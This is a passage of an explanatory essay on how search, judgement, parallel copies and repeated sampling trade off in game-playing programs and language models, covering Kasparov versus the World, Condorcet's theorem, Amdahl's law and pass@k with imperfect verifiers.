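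Neural networks can now play chess at a very high level without searching during a game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to evaluate the possible moves in 10 million human games, producing 15.3 billion training examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these evaluations from the position alone. The largest version had 270 million adjustable values and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

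The network could not have memorised the answers to all the new positions it faced. The authors conclude that it had learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations. But Stockfish had produced those evaluations by searching billions of moves, so the experiment shows that search can be done in advance, not that strong chess requires none.

A good network can also recognise features of a position that an ordinary search would find only slowly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example of a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. A program that counts pieces may evaluate the stronger side as winning however many turns it looks ahead, because the extra pieces remain on the board. The paper's network found the only move that held the draw and correctly evaluated the position as drawn.

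*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. BT4's policy network, used alone, won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, since a player with a 55% chance of winning each game would win five in a row about one time in twenty. The paper also tests BT4 on thousands of puzzles that require checkmate in one to five moves.

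The strongest programs still search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as combining alpha-beta search with a neural network that helps evaluate positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, which also searches but relies more on its network. At those ratings, Stockfish would score about 77% against Leela, counting draws as half a point. The searchless network's rating of 2,895 isn't comparable because it comes from games on Lichess. A program that evaluates positions better can thus lose to one that searches faster, if the faster program also evaluates positions well, as Stockfish now does.

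### What better judgement is worth

The formula for the size of a game tree suggests that good judgement saves more search the further ahead a player looks. If a player can safely ignore all but 5 of the 35 moves available at each turn, a search d turns deep shrinks by a factor of 7ᵈ, which is about 2,400 for four turns and 280 million for ten. No single number can therefore express how much search a given improvement in judgement will save.

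AlphaGo Zero gives a rough estimate, for one program, of how much extra search would match an improvement in judgement. Silver and colleagues found that, at five seconds per move, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Some of this gain came from faster computation, but most came from better judgement. At its training speed of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, the program could run about 20,000 in five seconds. If the larger network was about as fast, search added 2,130 points over a little more than four tenfold increases in simulations, or roughly 500 points per increase. At that rate, matching the 1,200 points from the two improvements would take about 250 times as much search.

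This is an average over a wide range, and the first simulations probably helped more than the last. Extending Jones's exchange rate, at which 15 times as much search replaces 10 times as much training, has the same problem. His largest search was 512 times his smallest, which is equivalent to about 200 times as much training. If the rate stayed the same, a program would need about 11 million times as much search at every move to make up for a millionfold difference in training. The levelling-off in his results suggests that it would need even more.

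Chess and Go are finite, so in principle even a program with no judgement could play perfectly by searching the whole game tree. Enough search can therefore always overcome a weak player's disadvantage, whereas the guesser who tries only even numbers will never find an odd one. But faster hardware alone would not have closed the gap between Deep Blue and Lee Sedol in Go, because a thousandfold speedup would have let Deep Blue search only about one turn further, or two and a half with perfect pruning.

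## Many minds at once

In 1999, two years after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess on the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. The game was a real counterpart to the thought experiment about ten thousand physicists trying to match Einstein. Nearly all of Kasparov's opponents were far weaker than he was, and they had to agree on each move. Kasparov won, but the game took four months, and his opponents could have drawn until their 54th move.

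### Kasparov against the World

Microsoft hosted the game on its MSN Gaming Zone website, and Kasparov played White. Every other day at 3 p.m. the site posted Kasparov's move, and anyone could vote on the reply until 9 the next morning (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999). The World Team played the move with the most votes.

About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted during the game, and a typical move drew about 5,000 votes. According to *Kasparov versus the World*, an essay on Michael Nielsen's website, the voters ranged from grandmasters to beginners. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

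Four young players, aged 14 to 19, acted as coaches and each recommended a move every turn. The most influential was Irina Krush, who was 15 and had recently become US women's champion. A chess player who commented on the essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above her. By the Elo formula, that would make him about a 6-to-1 to 10-to-1 favourite in an ordinary game.

For the tenth move, Krush proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game, which she had found while looking at positions on a pocket chess set. It attacked two of Kasparov's central pawns, and it won 53% of the vote after Krush persuaded another coach, Elisabeth Pähtz, to recommend it too. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

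From then until move 50, the World Team played Krush's recommendation every time, though some votes were close. On move 26, the other three coaches all preferred a different move, and hers won by 42.61% to 42.14%, a margin of about two dozen votes out of 5,000.

After 50 moves each side had one queen, and the World Team had two pawns to Kasparov's one. Computer analysis later showed the position was a draw with best play. The crowd then rejected Krush's advice on moves 51 and 52 and made the losing mistake on move 54. On move 58, an email failure kept her recommendation off the site, and the crowd chose a move that regulars on the game's online forum knew would lose quickly. Some of them protested by voting to give away the queen, and Microsoft threw out that vote because people had voted more than once. The World Team resigned on 22 October, after Kasparov announced a forced checkmate that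 a computer program had found.

Kasparov said that he had never put as much effort into any other game, and he later wrote a book about it. He often couldn't tell who was winning, and thought he had gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. He also consulted other strong players and chess programs, and he read the World Team's public discussions during the game.

### Numbers or coordination

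One of the voters commented on the essay that he had expected Kasparov to crush the crowd. He reasoned that most people would follow one of the coaches but weren't good enough to judge which coach was right. The World Team would in effect pick a coach at random each turn, so it should have played no better than the coaches.

Uninformed votes scatter, which helps explain how the World Team avoided bad moves. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, half the voters choose among them at random, and the other half divide equally between two sensible moves. Each bad move gets under 2% of the vote, and each sensible one gets more than 25%. A crowd can therefore include thousands of weak players without blundering. But scattered votes don't explain how the World Team found good moves.

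The good moves came from many people. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the 15th. The Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during a break from the game, found the 18th. A forum member known as "Yasha" first suggested the 26th. Krush collected such ideas in a public analysis tree, which listed possible moves, replies and the best arguments for and against each line. This saved people from analysing moves that someone had already refuted.

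The tree also let weaker players contribute. Proving that a chess move is good is very hard, but a single strong reply can prove that it is bad, and an amateur with a chess program can sometimes find that reply. On move 19, forum members found a flaw in a move recommended by a group of Russian grandmasters, and the World Team played a different one.

*Kasparov versus the World* credits this coordination for the result. It notes that the former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier internet crowd, which was large but had no comparable system for working together. This suggests that coordination mattered, but the comparison covers only two games, which also differed in other ways.

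There were also far fewer analysts than voters. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest gathered around the forum, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. A commenter on the essay argued that Krush and Khalifman deserved most of the credit, and that the average strength of the crowd was irrelevant. Kasparov and twenty beginners would be a very strong team if the beginners did what he told them.

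The same commenter put Khalifman only about 150 points below Kasparov, which corresponds to odds of 2.4 to 1 in Kasparov's favour. He added that a slow game helps the weaker side, because people can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. In games played at about one move a day, he was having trouble with opponents rated 1,000 points below him, although the rating formula would make him a 300-to-1 favourite in ordinary play.

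I think coordination explains more of the result than the number of players does. Having more players helped mainly by making it more likely that someone would have a good idea or spot a mistake. The game is good evidence that a well-organised group with plenty of time can play somewhat better than its best members, but much weaker evidence that thousands of amateurs could have done the same without the grandmasters.

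Coordination also had a drawback. The forum chose the losing move on turn 54, and Krush recommended it. Forum members had been using tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with very few pieces. The available tablebases covered five pieces and the position had seven, so people studied simpler versions with pawns missing. This was misleading, because some positions were drawn with both black pawns on the board, lost with one, and drawn with none. Etienne Bacrot, a coach who worked separately from the forum, recommended a move that would have drawn.

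### When a majority is right

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the basic theorem about majority votes in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three voters each independently have a 60% chance of picking the right one. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

For 101 voters, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is

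Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. At p = 60% this comes to about 98%. Even voters who are right 51% of the time can form a reliable majority, though it takes about 10,000 of them to reach the same 98%.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. A vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters already have. When a problem is too hard for them and a wrong answer looks more attractive than the right one, a larger crowd is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

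The group would almost always succeed if it had a verifier to pick out the right answer. If 101 people each have a 40% chance of finding that answer, the chance that none of them finds it is about 4 × 10⁻²³, so somebody almost certainly has it. The group fails only because it chooses by vote. When a question has many possible answers, 40% can be enough to win the vote if the rest is split among wrong answers. Several of the World Team's best moves won with less than half the vote.

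Condorcet's result depends on voters making errors independently, which real crowds rarely do. Suppose three quarters of the questions are ordinary ones that each voter gets right 70% of the time, and the rest are trick questions that each voter gets right only 30% of the time. The voters are still right 60% of the time on average. But a majority of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick questions wrong, so it scores about 75%, instead of the 98% it would score if errors were independent. Adding more voters can't raise the score above 75%, because most of them will still get the trick questions wrong.

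Statisticians sometimes describe such a group by its effective size. If the correlation between any two voters' results is r, then n voters are about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, a group of 101 counts as about nine people, and even 5,000 count as only ten. At 60% accuracy, a majority of nine independent voters is right about 73% of the time. Most of the people who voted against Kasparov were choosing among the same four recommendations, so their effective number was probably tiny.

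A million copies of one mind might make different random slips, which a vote would remove, but they would share every misconception.

### The part that has to wait

Even a group that makes no mistakes may be unable to divide its work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the resulting limit in 1967. If a fraction s of a task has to happen in sequence and N workers can share the rest equally, then together they finish

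1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one worker would.

Suppose a job takes one person ten hours, including one hour of planning that nobody else can help with. Ten people need 1.9 hours, so they are 5.3 times as fast. A hundred people are 9.2 times as fast. A million people finish the shared part in a fraction of a second, but they still wait an hour for the plan, so they can never be more than ten times as fast as one person.

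The World Team had a bottleneck of this sort. Thousands of people could examine different lines at the same time, but only Krush, who was still at school, was combining the results. More volunteers would have given her more to read, and on move 58 she could not stay up late enough to finish her analysis.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. In ten hours, the million people could do an hour of planning and then nine million hours of other work. Extra copies can therefore get much more done even when they can't finish any one job much sooner. The law also leaves out communication overhead, which can be large. Deep Blue's chips, for example, ran at about a fifth of their combined capacity.

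### Problems that may be inherently serial

Amdahl's law assumes that part of a task has to happen in sequence without explaining why, so a cleverer method might still divide that part. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that for many important problems no such method exists, so progress on them requires more steps in sequence and not only more parallel computation.

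In an easy Sudoku puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, so several people could work on it at once. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

A cleaner example is Rule 110, which generates a pattern of 0s and 1s row by row. Each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is 0 if those three cells are 111, 100 or 000, and otherwise it is 1. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the first six rows are

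1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001.

In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each row of cells depends on the row before it. With one worker per cell, a wide row takes no longer to compute than a narrow one, but workers going row by row can't start on row 1,000 until row 999 is ready. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable first row, so a general shortcut for predicting its later rows would also be a shortcut for a vast range of other problems.

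Many workers can add a million numbers in parallel, even though the task looks like a sequence of a million steps. Half a million workers can each add a pair of numbers, then a quarter of a million can each add a pair of the results, and so on. The total is ready after about 20 rounds, because a million is roughly 2²⁰.

The formal definition generalises this difference. It uses circuits made of layers of simple gates, including majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. All the gates in a layer work at once, but each layer has to wait for the one before. A problem belongs to the class TC if such circuits can solve inputs of size N with the number of gates per layer growing no faster than some fixed power of N, and the number of layers no faster than some fixed power of log N. Liu and colleagues call problems in TC parallel and all others inherently serial. They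 conjecture that predicting patterns like Rule 110, simulating many colliding bodies, making long sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial in general.

Extra copies can still replace sequential steps by guessing, but very inefficiently. Someone could guess the whole sequence, then have many workers check in parallel whether each step follows from the last. Liu and colleagues note that the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If each step has two equally likely outcomes, a million copies can cover only about 20 steps, for the same reason that they barely help with Gödel's search for proofs. By contrast, a mind a million times faster could carry out a million steps in the time an ordinary mind takes for one.

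### Why writing out the steps helps

The hypothesis also applies to transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes the whole input at once. It can therefore carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps in a single pass, however long the problem is. Making the layers wider lets it do more work in each step but doesn't add steps.

A model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning. It produces one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the input and runs again, so later passes can build on earlier results. If a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens, its last token can depend on up to 100,000 sequential layers of computation. A transformer that could not predict row 1,000 of Rule 110 in one pass could in principle write out the rows one at a time.

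Liu and colleagues cite experiments that fit this picture. On four sets of mathematics problems, longer chains of reasoning did better than majority votes over shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Among networks trained to control a simulated humanoid robot, one with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many connections.

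These results show that computation is often better done in sequence than in parallel, but not that the problems are inherently serial in the formal sense, which concerns how the number of steps grows as problems get longer. A shallow circuit can easily solve a school mathematics problem that takes ten steps.

The formal argument also has limits, most of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that TC is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The claims are also about the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most practical examples or give good enough approximate answers.

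For problems outside P, the amount of computation matters more than the order in which it is done. In Gödel's search, one very fast machine is no better than many slower ones. Sudoku is an awkward example because, on grids of arbitrary size, it is NP-complete and so probably outside P. A solver that gets stuck can divide the work by giving each possible guess to a different machine.

### Guessing the whole sequence at once

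Some computations that experts used to call inherently sequential can be parallelized. Recurrent neural networks read their input one item at a time and update an internal state after each item, so a sequence of length T seems to require T steps. Transformers replaced these networks partly because transformers make better use of parallel hardware. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) develops methods that can often reduce the number of sequential steps to roughly (log T)². For a million items, that is about 400 steps, ignoring constant factors.

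The method starts by guessing all the network's states at once. Each processor then checks whether one state follows correctly from the one before it. The processors use the errors to correct the whole sequence, combining the corrections in pairs, much as they would add a million numbers. They repeat this until the errors disappear. Because each new guess uses the errors in the last one, the method avoids the exponential number of guesses that blind guessing would need.

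Whether this saves time depends on how errors spread. In a stable system, the effect of a small change dies away, so a wrong guess early in the sequence does little damage, and the number of correction rounds grows only with log T. In an unstable system, small errors grow, as they do in a weather forecast. The method still reaches the right answer in at most T rounds, but it saves no time if it needs all of them.

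This is consistent with the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which allows parallel shortcuts in particular cases. But it means that a long chain of dependent steps doesn't by itself show that extra copies are useless. One also has to know whether the later steps are sensitive to the details of the earlier ones.

### Teams of AI agents

This bears on whether AI developers should assign a task to one AI agent or to a team of agents that divide the work and exchange messages. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take a series of actions.

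Using several agents should help much more on some tasks than on others. Many agents can search different documents at the same time, but fewer can usefully help plan how to craft an object in the video game Minecraft, where the player may have to make other items first. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares arrangements of agents on six benchmarks, including BrowseComp Plus, which tests research across many documents, and Plancraft, which tests Minecraft planning. To isolate the effect of the arrangement, all the agents get the same tools and see information in the same format, and none of the models receives extra training.

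Small differences are hard to detect in such a comparison when there are few tasks. The comparison uses 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks and 50 from another, but only 20 from each of the two that test software and command-line work, because those are expensive to run. If an agent solves 10 of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If it solves 50 of 100, the range is about 40% to 60%.

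A fair test also has to account for the extra computation a team uses. Suppose a single agent succeeds 40% of the time and a team of five succeeds 60% of the time. Five independent attempts by the single agent would include at least one success 92% of the time. If a reliable verifier can pick out that success, the team has wasted most of its extra computation. If there is no verifier and the answer is a simple yes or no, a majority vote over the five independent attempts would be right only 32% of the time, so the team would do much better.

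*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites a study that, according to its title, found that single agents outperform teams on multi-hop reasoning when both have the same budget of thinking tokens. Multi-hop questions require a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director, so an agent must finish one step before it knows what to look up next. If the arguments about serial depth are right, teams should do badly on such questions.

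The 2026 paper also objects that researchers have derived their principles for scaling up agent systems without including a user. For agents that serve users, it puts the burden of proof on those who favour a team of agents. One reason to agree is that an agent helping someone fix a phone may have to ask them to change a setting and wait to hear what happened, and adding more agents will not make that person answer faster.

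## Sampling a language model thousands of times

The simplest way to use many copies of a language model is to give them all the same problem and let them work without communicating. A model picks each token partly at random, so the copies produce different attempts. Any number of computers can share the work. This is about as close as a real system comes to the educated monkey's independent trials.

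*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of this method. It used five sets of problems: school math word problems (GSM8K), harder math problems (MATH), math problems written in the language of the proof checker Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming competition problems (CodeContests), and real software bugs reported on GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). The researchers sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. They stopped at 250 for SWE-bench Lite because each attempt is a long exchange in which the model explores and edits a codebase.

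Their main measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Another name for it is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts per problem. Suppose a model makes N attempts at a problem and c of them are correct. The chance that k attempts, picked at random from those N, include a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k picks miss. With one correct attempt out of ten, for example, five picks miss it in 126 of 252 cases, so pass@5 is 50%. Averaging over all the problems gives the coverage.

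### What more attempts achieved

| Problems | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| CodeContests | All eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite issues in a single attempt, using a mixture of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The weaker DeepSeek model solved 56% with 250 attempts per issue. This comparison favours the weaker model, since the stronger system had only one attempt. But the DeepSeek model also solved more issues for less money than either stronger model when all three used the same software framework. With five attempts per issue, it solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total.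 One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

A small model with many attempts does better than a large model with fewer attempts on some tasks but not others. Brown and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 at equal computation. The small version had higher coverage on all three sets of mathematics problems, but the large one was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

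The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. By the rule for a run of failures, their success rate per attempt on any one of those problems is probably below 0.0003, but it could be one in a million or zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If they are right, better training data let Gemma-2B solve some of the problems that Pythia failed to solve in 10,000 attempts. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the largest Pythia model has several times as many parameters as Gemma-2B.

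The SWE-bench percentages depend on software tests that are not always reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution, though removing those problems barely changed their results. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a separate selection of 500 problems from the same benchmark, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems had also been in leading models' training data. Epoch AI now rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed. Faulty tests matter less when every system is scored with the same ones, as in the comparison above, but they make a score of 56% hard to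 interpret.

### Why coverage rises slowly

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes most of their results:

coverage ≈ exp(a kᵇ),

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the problems. For the DeepSeek model, the results for 1 and 250 attempts give a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. The formula then predicts 27% coverage with five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%. It also predicts that reaching 75% would take about 7,000 attempts per issue, and reaching 90% nearly 900,000. At the prices above, the 250 attempts cost about $540 for all 300 issues, and 900,000 would cost almost $2 million. Nobody has tested whether the formula holds that far.

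Repeated sampling solves new problems much more slowly than the formula for repeated trials would suggest. Gemma-2B's average success rate per attempt on CodeContests was 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. If every problem had that success rate, 10,000 attempts at each would solve 86% of them, but they solved only 7.1% because success rates vary widely between problems. A few problems have rates well above 1 in 5,000, and the model solves those early, but most have rates far below it.

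Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how these differences produce the fitted curve. On each of 128 MATH problems, the Pythia models' chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − p)ᵏ predicts. But now suppose that a benchmark's hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all those values of p, which is

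1 / (k + 1).

After 9 attempts at each problem, a tenth of the problems remain unsolved, and after 99 attempts, a hundredth. As attempts increase, the chance that a given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially, but the unsolved share of all problems falls only in roughly inverse proportion to the number of attempts, because the problems that remain are increasingly the hard ones.

Real benchmarks often have even more problems with tiny hit rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that coverage follows the fitted curve at large k only if the number of problems with hit rates near p grows in proportion to p^(β−1) as p approaches zero, where β is the absolute value of the exponent b. For the DeepSeek model, β is about 0.21, so once coverage is high, halving the unsolved share would take about 28 times as many attempts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also derives a rising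 coverage curve from a mixture of easy and difficult problems.

Coverage will not necessarily reach 100% with more attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that it approaches 1 minus the share of problems whose hit rate is exactly zero. A curve that is still rising after 10,000 attempts cannot show how large that share is.

Models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, a weaker model's curve looked like a stronger model's curve shifted to the right. The weaker model would then need a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach any given coverage, much like the exchange rate Jones found between training and search in Hex. This is good evidence that extra attempts can make up for differences between closely related models on problems that both can sometimes solve.

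### Finding the correct attempt

High coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. On CodeContests, SWE-bench Lite and MiniF2F-MATH, tests or a proof checker can do this. On GSM8K and MATH, the researchers could calculate coverage only because they had the answer key.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose an answer without the key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and holding a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. The largest accuracy gain among the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra attempts produced a correct answer to about 20 more of the 128 problems, but the method that improved most selected a correct answer for only about one more.

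Voting stops improving with more attempts because a rare correct answer never becomes the most common one. As with Condorcet's voters, a larger vote only makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. Bay and Yearick show that as attempts increase, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They find that the vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts and that further attempts can lower accuracy.

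### Lucky answers

Coverage may count some guesses as successes. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that printed random numbers in that range would have a 63% chance of printing the right answer within 1,000 attempts, and would almost certainly do so within 10,000. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that pass@k is vulnerable to lucky guesses when k is large, because one correct final answer earns full credit and benchmarks usually ignore the reasoning.

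Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the expected answer, reading three from each of 35 problems. The reasoning was sound in 96 and faulty in 6. The other three came from a problem whose answer key was wrong, so the small model had received credit for a mistake. The 70-billion-parameter version never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, and this problem was the only one in GSM8K on which it scored zero.

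These results suggest that most successes on GSM8K were genuine. But they are weaker evidence about problems that a model almost never solves, where guesses should make up a larger share of the successes. Only 15 of the 105 solutions came from problems with a hit rate of 10% or less, and GSM8K is the easiest of the five sets. Nobody has done a similar check on the 57% of MATH problems that Pythia-160M eventually solved.

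A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines it with the same formula as pass@k. If a model gives the right answer in four of ten attempts, pass@5 is about 98%. If only one of those four has correct reasoning, CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

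Since nobody can read millions of solutions, another language model judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by inserting errors into the reasoning and the final answer separately. With two of the models tested, the score fell sharply when the final answer was wrong, which suggests that the judge relies heavily on the answer when it is supposed to assess the reasoning. The average difference between the strict measure and ordinary pass@k fell from 19.7 to 4.1 points across two generations of models. This could mean that newer models guess less, but a judge that mostly follows the final answer would produce the same change as models got more answers right.

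### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

One way to select an answer is to keep sampling until one passes an automatic verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this method is only as reliable as the verifier.

Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of being correct and passing, and a probability q of being wrong but passing anyway. All other attempts fail, with probability 1 − p − q, and the search continues. The first answer to pass could be a correct one on the first attempt, or a correct one on the second attempt after a failure, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

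p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p / (p + q).

The number of attempts does not affect the chance that an accepted answer is right. Suppose each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of being correct and passing the tests, and q = 0.002 of being wrong and passing them. Ten thousand attempts would yield about 10 correct accepted answers and 20 wrong ones. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, would be above 99.99%, but an accepted answer picked at random would still be wrong two times in three.

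The verifier in this example rejects 499 out of every 500 wrong attempts, but it still fails because correct attempts are even rarer than its mistakes. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at this hit rate, it could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong attempts. At a hit rate of one in a million, it could accept only one in 9 million. Making up for a weaker model with more attempts therefore requires a more accurate verifier as well as more computing.

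Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an extended version, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They collected at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard for correctness. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off the digits after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

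Weaker models produced such false positives at a higher rate, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Those models could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts if they used the original tests as their verifier. Much of the difference came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would narrow it.

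False positives also become more common as the search goes on. The ratio of p to q is fixed for any one task, but a language model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and it is more likely to be wrong on the tasks that remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B. They assume that 58% of tasks are easy, with a hit rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a hit rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, accepted programs are right 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Unlimited attempts would raise overall accuracy only from 56% to 72%.

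If a faulty program does more harm than a correct one does good, it is better to stop sampling early. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of a false positive as four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When they set the harm high enough, the best number was zero. When they set it lower, some models did best with many more attempts, and the researchers could not explain why these models differed from the others. Their experiments cover only short programs with human-written tests. The formula applies to any search that stops at the first accepted answer, but the ceiling has to be measured for each kind of problem.

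A verifier that rejects correct answers does much less damage, because the search can usually find another that the verifier accepts. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Such errors lower p and lengthen the search, but p/(p + q) can still be close to 1 if q is small enough.

### Exact checkers and models that check their own work

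A proof checker avoids this ceiling. Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so q is zero and p/(p + q) is 1 for any p above zero. Every increase in coverage on MiniF2F-MATH was therefore an increase in problems solved. Most problems have no such checker, and a problem written in ordinary language first needs an accurate translation into a formal language.

Another option is to have the model check its own answers. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) uses a three-stage procedure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro first writes 200 answers to a question. It then judges each answer many times, and the average of its verdicts becomes the answer's score. If several answers score within five percentage points of the best, the model compares them in pairs, and the one that wins most often is the final answer.

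| Number correct | AIME (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-checking over 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Taking five times as many votes made almost no difference, but self-checking did better than voting in all four tests. For example, on one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers were "1", which is wrong, and only one was "601", which is right. Voting picks "1". Self-checking picks "601", which scored 98%, compared with 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer and 36% for "1".

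Zhao and colleagues found that, among questions with at least one correct candidate, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew. They had expected more candidates to make the checker's job harder, since there would be more wrong answers to mistake for right ones. Their explanation is that some correct answers have clearer and more rigorous reasoning than others, and a larger sample is more likely to include one that is easy to verify. Comparing candidates also helps, because the places where they disagree show where to look for errors.

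The method takes a lot of computation. Scoring 200 answers 50 times each, as in some of the experiments, requires 10,000 checks per question. The evidence is also limited, because each score comes from a single run and the advantage over voting on AIME is four problems out of 15. Still, the improvement from 75 to 97 on LiveBench Reasoning is too large to be only luck, and it shows that the plateau in voting comes partly from the selection method. Self-checking can raise the false-positive ceiling, but not remove it, to the extent that the model can recognise good reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that leading models were remarkably poor at this unless they were told how to do it.

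### Starting again or building on earlier attempts

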